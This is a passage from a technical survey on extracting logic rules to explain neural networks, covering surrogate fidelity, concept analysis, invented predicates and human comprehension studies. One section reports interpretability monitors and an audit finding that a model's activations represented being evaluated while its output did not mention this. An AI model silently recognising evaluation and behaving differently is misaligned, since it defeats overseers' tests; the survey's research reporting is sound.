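A surrogate can match a network's answers using rules unrelated to how the network works. Fossemò and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people, who may prefer a dish for reasons other than those in the rule. They kept the features in each learned theory, replaced ILASP's weights and priorities with ones based on the person's own ratings, and checked how often the two versions agreed. For the surrogates with 74% fidelity, they agreed 61% of the time. Because this check uses the person's stated tastes, the disagreements could come from the surrogate, the network or the way the ratings became weights, so the result reveals little about how the network reaches its answers.

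More queries can solve part of the problem. Suppose every short car in the auditor's sample is closed and every long car is open. A network that responds only to length would give the same answers as the rule "a closed car". A train with one long closed car would distinguish them. But if two mechanisms give the same answer to every input, no query can distinguish them. The difference still matters if the auditor wants to predict how the network will behave after further training. Taking the rules' vocabulary from the network's internal features may help in such cases.

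Some audits need only a model's outputs. Blum and colleagues, and later Ozaki and colleagues, looked for links between occupation and gender in BERT-type language models, which predict missing words in a sentence. If a model consistently chooses "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, its behaviour is biased regardless of what happens inside it, and a rule that accurately describes that behaviour is enough to report the problem. Both groups found such biases, as earlier studies had.

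The rule may still cover more cases than the auditor tested. Such studies usually insert an occupation into a fixed sentence, and Blum and colleagues cite research in which changing only the sentence's tense changed the link between gender and occupation. A rule learned from present-tense sentences may therefore be wrong about how the same model handles past-tense sentences.

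## Experiments that take the rules' vocabulary from inside the network

A rule can refer only to the predicates given to the learner, but a network's output may depend on a feature that none of them describes. This probably happened in the recipe study, where the word "meat" had to stand for six ingredients that the network could distinguish. More examples or a better search won't solve this, but taking predicates from the network's internal activity might.

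### What a missing predicate does to a rule

Suppose a network classifies a train as eastbound if it has a red closed car, but the auditor's facts record only length and roof. The auditor shows the network ten trains, each with one short closed car. Six of the cars are red and four are blue, so the network classifies the six trains with red cars as eastbound. Apart from the names, the facts about all ten trains are identical, so any clause that doesn't name a particular train or car covers either all ten or none. The lgg of the six eastbound trains therefore also covers the other four, which, as we saw earlier, is the sign of an inadequate language.

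A learner that tolerates errors may return "a closed car", which is wrong about four of the ten trains, while one that tolerates no errors can only list the six trains by name. A vocabulary that is too fine also leads to long lists. If the network responds to any warm colour but the facts include only exact shades of paint, the learner needs a clause for every shade, and its rules will miss any warm shade that was not in the sample.

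The problem is harder to notice when another predicate happens to correlate with the missing one. Suppose the six red cars are short and the four blue ones are long. The rule "a car both short and closed" then agrees with the network on all ten trains, although the network ignores length. Painting a short car blue changes the network's answer but not the rule's. An auditor can discover this by querying the network, but only if they think to vary the colour, which the facts don't mention.

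Looking inside the network doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because people can also give an internal feature the wrong name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes one feature that is active on phrases such as "First, I need to define the user inputs". The feature is also active on simple descriptions phrased this way, and inactive when the same reasoning is written in the passive voice or the third person, so "reasoning" would be the wrong name for it. A rule that used the feature under that name might predict the model's behaviour well and still mislead its readers.

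### Finding a human concept in a layer

An image network processes a picture in layers. A convolutional layer applies many small pattern detectors, or filters, at every position in the picture. At each position it outputs a list of numbers, one per filter. These numbers are the layer's activations.

Concept analysis tests whether the activations contain information about a concept that people have chosen, such as "nose". Researchers collect pictures with the noses marked and train a simple classifier to predict, from the activations at a position, whether a nose is there. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and detects a nose if the total exceeds a threshold. The list of weights is called the concept vector. With a concept vector of (2, −1, 0.5) and a threshold of 1, the activations 1, 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of 1.7, so the classifier detects a nose.

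The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates how well the layer encodes the concept, but only if the classifier is simple. A complicated one might learn to find noses from activations that contain little more than the raw picture, so its accuracy would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

Someone also has to choose the concepts. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) point out in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* that a fixed list restricts the explanation to what the designers expected to find.

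### Faces with the parts in the wrong place

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) used concept analysis to supply the facts for a rule learner. They created pictures of faces by covering the original eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture and pasting in parts cut from other faces. The parts were in the right places in half of the pictures and mixed up in the other half.

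They took three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, that had already learned to classify everyday photographs. They retrained the last few layers of each on 18,002 of the face pictures. All three then distinguished correct from scrambled faces with over 99% accuracy on 1,998 new pictures. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. Train concept classifiers for eyes, nose and mouth, using about 450 pictures with marked parts for each concept. Repeated runs gave different concept vectors, so Rabold and colleagues averaged 15 runs for each layer and then chose the best layer for each concept.
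2. Choose 100 pictures, 50 that the network classified as faces and 50 that it didn't, taking those with confidence scores closest to the dividing line.
3. Run the concept classifiers on these pictures. Each produces a mask, which marks the positions where it detects the concept. A program takes the centre of the largest marked area as the position of the part (or the two largest areas, for the eyes) and writes facts about which parts are above or to the left of which.
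4. Give Aleph these facts, with the network's answers as labels.

The masks were rough. Rabold and colleagues divided the overlap between the predicted and correct areas by the total area the two cover, and reported values above 0.22. For two areas of equal size, a value of 0.22 means that only 36% of each lies within the other. They attribute the roughness partly to the low resolution of the activations. Rough masks may be good enough here, since the facts depend only on the centre of each area.

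Aleph learned the same rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt:

```
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).
```

A picture is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part, C, above the nose. C must be an eye, because the eyes are the only parts left. For AlexNet, the rule required a part above both the nose and the mouth, and to the left of the nose. The table shows fidelity on the 1,998 test pictures, which included the 100 used for learning.

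| Network | Fidelity | Pictures on which rule and network disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt | 99.75% | 5 |
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |

Although the first rule mentions only one eye, it covers the correct arrangement and none of the scrambled ones if scrambling only rearranges the four parts among the same four places. The two eyes are interchangeable, so there are twelve arrangements, one correct and eleven scrambled. A nose with an eye above it and a mouth below it must be in the middle, which puts the mouth at the bottom and both eyes at the top. The rule would also cover a face with one eye, or with its second eye on the chin, but the data contained no such pictures.

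AlexNet's rule doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth, but it probably still excludes most faces in which the two have swapped places. If all eleven scrambled arrangements were equally common, about 90 test pictures would have this swap, and a rule that covered them all would disagree with the network far more than 19 times. The likely reason is the condition "to the left of the nose". One part counts as being to the left of another only if it isn't too far above or below it, and a nose in the mouth's place may be too far below the eye.

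### Does the network use the concepts?

High fidelity is weak evidence about how these networks work. Each network was over 99% accurate, and the rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt matches the definition of a correct face. Someone could have written this rule from the definition without running the networks. Given correct facts about the parts, the rule would have agreed with each network on more than 99% of the pictures.

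A network that ignored the eyes and checked only that the nose is in the middle and the mouth at the bottom would also classify all twelve arrangements correctly, because only the correct arrangement passes this check. A rule that mentions an eye would then have perfect fidelity to the network but give the wrong reason for its answers. Removing the eyes from a correct face would expose the error, because the network would still classify the face as correct.

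The success of the concept classifiers doesn't show that the networks use those concepts to decide either. Suppose one activation is high for closed cars and another for red cars, and the network's last step multiplies the second by zero. A concept classifier can detect red cars perfectly from the second activation, even though that activation has no effect on the answer. In the face study, the classifiers found the facial parts most easily in earlier layers, but Rabold and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers. The earlier layers probably encoded noses before the networks had seen any scrambled faces. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may not match the features the networks use to decide. They suggest either starting with a much larger set of concepts, since ILP is good at rejecting irrelevant information, or letting a program discover the concepts.

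Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that concept classifiers, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare the problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that predicted the emotions in the photographs. One precaution is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network and see whether the results get worse.

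### Switching the concepts off

A more direct test of whether a network uses a feature is to remove the feature and see how the network's answers change. Finzel and colleagues did this with CoReX, a system that also learns rules with Aleph but doesn't start from a list of human concepts. It treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept and calculates how much the filter contributed to an answer. It does this by passing the network's score for a class back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. If two units contributed 6 and 2 to a score of 8, they receive three quarters and one quarter of it.

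CoReX keeps the filters with the most relevance, outlines the part of the picture that each responds to, and writes facts about where these parts lie in relation to one another. People name the filters afterwards by looking at pictures in which each one matters most. Here is a rule for telling teapots from vases:

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle)).
```

It means that A is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle and both count in favour of "teapot". It doesn't cover a teapot that faces left, so a complete description needs other clauses.

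Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the scrambled faces, on photographs of women and men, on teapots and vases, and on microscope images of tumours and healthy tissue. They first switched off all the filters CoReX had classed as irrelevant, then the filters in the learned rules as well. The table shows the network's F1 score in each case. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. For the photographs of people, the rules in the table describe women.

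| Pictures | Fidelity | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled faces, training | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Scrambled faces, test | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, training | 100% | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women and men, test | 99.8% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
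| Tumours, training | 100% | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Tumours, test | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network for scrambled faces clearly depended on the filters in its rules. Its F1 of 0.669 is close to the 0.667 a classifier would score by calling every picture a face when half of them are, so the network may have lost all ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart. The effect was much smaller for the photographs of women and men, and smaller still for rules that described men.

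Switching off the rule's filters made practically no difference to how well the network classified teapots and tumours. The rules for teapots agreed with the network on 99.7% of pictures, yet the network classified just as well without the filters for spouts and handles. Either those filters were unnecessary or the remaining ones held the same information. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not perfectly support their hypothesis but still consider them strong support. That seems too generous for teapots and tumours, which are two of the four kinds of picture.

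Even the result for faces needs a further comparison. The drop was largest where the rules contained the most filters, and switching off any 44 relevant filters might have caused a similar drop. Finzel and colleagues don't report removing the same number of relevant filters that were not in the rules. The result therefore shows that the network needed these filters, but not that Aleph had picked the ones that mattered most.

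The test also leaves out relations, because CoReX can switch off a filter in the network but can forbid a relation such as "right of" only in the rules. The scrambled faces provide separate evidence that the network uses positions, since correct and scrambled faces contain the same parts and a network can hardly separate them otherwise. But a teapot and a vase usually have different parts, so the network could tell them apart by recognising a spout, wherever it was.

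The fidelity figures are probably too high as well. Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules for the training and test pictures, and apparently measured the fidelity of each set of rules on the same pictures it was learned from. Also, when no rule covers a positive example, Aleph adds that example to its theory as a separate fact. If those facts counted towards fidelity, the theory was bound to cover every positive example.

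One rule for recognising women relied on a filter that responded to a stripe at the edge of a picture. When Finzel and colleagues stopped Aleph from using that filter, it found other rules that covered all the same examples except the picture with the stripe. So more than one vocabulary could describe the network's answers almost equally well. Excluding the filter changed only the rules, since the filter was still in the network.

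### Predicates that the learner invents

Two recent systems learn predicates and rules together from raw data. They train a new network rather than describing an existing one, and part of the new network has a structure that a program can read as rules.

*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents NeurRL, which learns rules from sequences of measurements such as heartbeats. It cuts each sequence into short pieces and groups similar pieces into a few clusters. Each cluster becomes a predicate with a name like "pattern 2", and other predicates record which region of the sequence a piece lies in. In the part of the network that learns rules, the weights into each unit add up to one, so a large weight means the unit depends heavily on one condition. A program multiplies the layers' weights together and keeps the conditions whose values exceed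 a threshold.

One rule for heartbeats requires pattern 2 in region 1 and pattern 1 in region 2. Gao and colleagues highlighted the matching parts of the signal on a plot and interpreted the rule as describing a signal that falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between 30 and 40. The rule's precision was 83% and its recall was 89%. On 13 standard datasets, NeurRL's rules were 84.2% accurate on average, and the network they came from was 89.1% accurate. If both figures come from the same test data, the rules and the network disagree on at least 4.9% of cases on average, so some information was lost in extracting the rules even though the network was designed to be interpretable.

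NeurRL also learned to distinguish handwritten digits, treating each picture as one long row of pixels cut into pieces of three. Its rule for telling a one from a zero refers to several of these pieces, which Gao and colleagues coloured in on the picture. People can see where the pieces are, but none of them has an obvious name.

Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, used language models to name the predicates in rules learned by γILP. Each task had 30 pictures of coloured shapes for training and 30 for testing. γILP groups similar shapes into clusters and learns rules with unnamed predicates. For each predicate, the researchers showed a language model the shapes in the relevant clusters and asked what they had in common or how they were related. A program then merged the answers into a more general rule.

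This worked well both when a picture was positive if it contained something red and when it was positive if it contained a triangle. In the first case, the language models described one predicate as "red squares" and the other as "red circles or triangles", and the merged rule was "something red". Both rules had perfect precision and recall, but with only 30 test pictures, a rule with a perfect score could still have an error rate of up to about 10%. The uncertainty is greater here because Gao and colleagues reported the best of ten runs.

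In the third task, a positive picture had two pairs of matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. γILP found a predicate for triangles of different colours and another for circles of different colours. The merged rule was "two objects with the same shape and different colours". It covers every positive picture, but it is too broad because it ignores the second pair, so it also covers a picture with a red triangle, a blue triangle, a circle and a square. Merging also widened the rule to include pairs of squares, which neither original predicate covered.

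People can sometimes name invented predicates, especially those that correspond to colours, simple shapes or rising and falling signals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 gave the same meanings for γILP's predicates, but neither study tested whether independent people would choose the same names. A name can also fit the examples someone looked at but not the rest of the cluster, and the program applies the rule to the whole cluster even where the name doesn't fit.

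### Large language models

No published study appears to fit first-order rules to the internal features of a large language model. Such rules could describe relations between words in a text, which a plain list of active features can't. For example, a rule might be "the model refuses a request if a feature for weapons is active on one word and a feature for instructions is active on a later word".

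One difficulty is the number of candidate predicates. If a sparse autoencoder provides 16,000 features and a rule may combine any two of them, there are about 128 million possible rules. By the earlier formula, a rule that fitted 217 random examples would have an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. With only a few examples, chance matches become a serious problem, as they did with the salmon. If every feature were active at random on half of all texts, about 16 of the 16,000 would match the labels of ten texts perfectly.

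Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's internal activity people can name. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the optimistic working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, a rule learner could use neurons as predicates without a sparse autoencoder. Lindsey (2026) is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety sooner. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defence.

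*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods.

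Such descriptions are free text, so someone would first have to translate them into facts, using predicates that are either true or false of each case, before a rule learner could use them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool whose output might be easier to convert, because it lists concepts that a model represents at a given layer. They present the result as preliminary. They evaluated how reliably the tool finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but not whether its concepts could serve as conditions in a rule.

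## Studies of whether people can use learned rules

Rules that describe a network are only useful to an auditor who can understand them, wherever their predicates come from. In 1988 the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs partly on this, and set three criteria:

- Weak: the program predicts better as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
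- Ultra-strong: it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than people who studied only the data.

ILP systems meet the strong criterion by design, because their output consists of clauses. The ultra-strong criterion went untested for almost thirty years, mainly because nobody had a measure of understanding. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, based one on the reading-comprehension tests that schools use. People study a rule briefly and then classify new cases, and their average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility for that group. Later studies subtract the accuracy of people who saw only the examples:

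effect of an explanation = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy with the examples alone.

A positive effect meets the ultra-strong criterion, and a negative one means that the explanation did harm.

### Family trees and made-up chemistry

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed short Prolog programs about a family tree to 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course. One program defined "grandparent" under the uninformative name p. Two of its clauses defined an invented predicate, p1, meaning "parent", with one clause for fathers and one for mothers. A third clause chained two p1 steps to define p. Without p1, the definition needs four clauses, one for each combination of father and mother.

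Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw q1 and q2. For each program, the students answered seven questions about who was related to whom and suggested a meaningful name for p.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
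| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a relation answered more questions correctly, but this could be because the same students were good at both tasks. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar names made the programs easier to understand. The invented predicate didn't generally help. It shortens "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three, but even there scores improved only under the hardest conditions, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

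Many of the wrong names were too narrow or too broad for the rule. Wrong names for "grandparent" were often too narrow, such as "grandfather". Half the students named "ancestor" wrongly, typically with something too broad, such as "related". An auditor who read the "ancestor" rule as "related" would think it covered cousins.

The second experiment, with 43 students, tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as a relation in made-up chemistry so that knowing about families wouldn't help. First, 22 students studied labelled examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote an answer, and one of them got it right. The other answers were often too specific or too general, and some covered negative examples that the students could see.

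Excluding the successful student, the students in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they saw the rules learned by Metagol, an ILP system, their average rose to 5.24. The remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

The rules clearly helped, though probably by less than these figures suggest. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given things, so a student who guessed would score about 2.5 on those alone. The average of 1.76 is lower than that, so many students probably left questions blank or chose "don't know".

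### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, looked for harm as well as benefit. Their ILP system learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and is much longer.

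Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many of the adults already played well. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. They recruited 90 people through a crowdsourcing site and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

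| Type of position | Result with explanations |
| --- | --- |
| Win in one move | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

When an experiment tests three types of position, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. By that threshold, the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit.

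Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by a "cognitive window", in which an explanation helps only if it is short enough to take in and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. People can see a one-move win for themselves, so a rule for it saves no effort. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, and people seem to have learned only parts of it. The explanation is plausible, but the estimated limits (two clauses for the crowd workers and four for a small group of students) come from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, so the window still needs an independent test. If it is roughly right, long surrogates, such as the 77 rules that described one of the graph networks, are unlikely to help people.

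The written answers also suggest that people can use a rule without being able to state it. When crowd workers described their strategy for two-move wins, only 2 of 37 descriptions were good in the group given explanations, and 1 of 33 in the group without them.

### Parts before the whole

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a long program is easier to learn in pieces. The program was merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Some learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Within each order, half saw explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed results from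 79 who had middling scores on a reasoning test, in four groups of about 20.

People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). This may be partly because they had practised sorting more recently when they took the final test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

Ai and colleagues also compared each person's weighings with those of standard sorting methods, and found that people had switched methods by the final test. But the evidence that explanations changed how people sorted is weak. The test had eight questions and the training only four, so people had twice as many chances to use any given method. In one group, the number who used insertion sort at least once rose from 7 to 18 out of 19, but the share of the group's answers that matched insertion sort rose only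 from 18% to 24%.

### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting studies, researchers wrote templates by hand to turn clauses into English, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step for the subject of finding faults in electrical circuits. Each circuit had exactly one faulty gate, and participants had to choose the test that would reveal the most about the faulty gate's location. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. An auditor with several surviving rules has the same problem when choosing which input to try next.

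An ILP system learned programs for this task from example circuits. Two coding language models translated the programs into English, and a reasoning model (DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) combined the translations into one explanation. Three language models rated these explanations higher than the handwritten templates from the two earlier studies.

The ratings did not reliably show whether an explanation was correct. Ai and colleagues checked the top quarter of the explanations by hand, and for one of the three lessons they had to reject high-scoring explanations for ignoring the circuit's structure, which they call a critical error.

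They then recruited 150 people and excluded six who took very long over the questions. Of the other 144 people, 40 learned without explanations, 62 with the language models' explanations and 42 with short ones written by experts. All trained on circuits. The test covered circuits and two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers had registered this analysis in advance, so it is the main result of the trial.

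Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who did well on their first trial. In this group, people given expert explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanations, by 1.08 standard deviations, and better than those given the language models' explanations, by 0.97. The language models' explanations gave no advantage over learning without explanations. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, because the experts' explanations were brief and kept to the main decision rule, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate.

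These subgroup results are tentative because they come from a single trial, and the subgroup that benefited differed between problems. People who spent longer reading the explanations benefited on the list problem, while fast readers benefited on the water-pipe problem, but only on the harder questions. If researchers try enough subgroups, some will show a large difference by chance. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well write better explanations, particularly if asked to be brief.

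### Would a reader notice that a rule is too broad?

In all these studies the rules were correct and people only had to apply them, whereas in auditing the rule itself may be wrong. For example, the earlier surrogate "a closed car" was for a network that requires one car to be both short and closed. Someone who understands the surrogate perfectly will still be wrong about four make-ups, but would get full marks on a comprehension test scored against it.

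The reader needs other information to notice the mistake. Most people would spot a bad definition of "grandparent" because they already know what a grandparent is. A network's behaviour is more like the made-up chemistry, where nothing the reader already knows conflicts with a wrong rule.

No published study appears to have asked people to find an over-general rule learned by ILP. The closest is an experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 adults checked specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must do and when. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan that met it would win, no plan could meet it, or some plan that met it would lose. A specification of the last kind is over-general in our sense, since it covers a plan it should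 exclude.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling every one valid would have averaged 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

A more readable format did not solve the problem either. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on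 anyone other than the papers' own authors.

Temporal logic is probably harder to check than a condition like "a closed car", because the reader has to imagine whole sequences of moves. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often people would miss an over-general clause, but it gives a reason to doubt that they would catch most such clauses just by reading.

Judging one case at a time seems to be easier. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this group did better than the participants in their own study, though the group also had more training and only two answers to choose from. Like Siu's participants, the group found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

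*DISCO* (2024) extracts rules from neural text classifiers, each linking a short string of words to the classifier's answer. Four machine-learning developers marked which rules looked like wrong reasons for a decision, such as one linking the words "in its" to a positive review. The developers agreed well on some datasets, but for one network trained on film reviews their agreement was −0.04, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Many of that network's rules linked fragments such as "n't" to a negative review, and it is hard to say whether that is a bad reason. Even high agreement would not show that the judgements were accurate, because all four developers could miss the same fault.

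Contrasting examples might help people read a rule more carefully. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) presents a program that explains a rule through near misses. The program replaces a condition with its opposite and looks for a real case that fits the altered rule but not the original. To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, it might offer Jodie as a near miss, who isn't Kate's grandfather because she is female. This draws attention to the conditions a rule has, but a rule usually over-generalises because a condition is missing. For "a closed car", the program could produce a train with an open car, but nothing in the rule would lead it to produce one that differs only in length.

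### What rules make easier

Rules are still worth giving to auditors, because a set of clauses is easier to search, test and correct than a table of weights. In a user study of *RuleMatrix* (2018), people used an interactive display of 20 rules extracted from a small neural network that predicts diabetes. One participant liked being able to look up a hypothesis in the rules and see how the model reacted and how much data supported it. Another had trouble with the requirement that all the conditions in a rule be true at the same time.

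People without training in logic can also learn to write formal queries about a system. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), such participants wrote queries about how a simulated car behaves and generally understood the results. When they made mistakes, they typically confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints. Ignoring constraints matters more here, because someone who skips one will misjudge which cases the query covers.

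The form of the rules also affects how well people can use them. In a decision list, a rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so people can't judge it without considering the earlier ones. The rules in a decision set have no order. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's classes three times as accurately from a decision set as from a decision list. But rules in a decision set can apply to the same case and give different answers, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) treats this as one of the flaws that can stop people from working out an explanation by hand.

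ILP clauses for a single concept avoid both problems. They have no order of priority, and they can't contradict one another because they all have the same head. If they contain no recursion or negation, an auditor can test them one at a time and trace any wrongly covered case to a particular clause. If that clause uses an invented predicate, the fault may be in the predicate's definition, which other clauses may also use.

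The effects of a correction are also predictable, so an auditor who adds a condition to a clause only has to recheck the trains that the old clause covered.

The participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to imagine the possible plans themselves. An auditor who can query the network can have a computer generate the possible trains instead. The auditor then only has to look at the trains on which the clause and the network disagree and decide which condition is missing.
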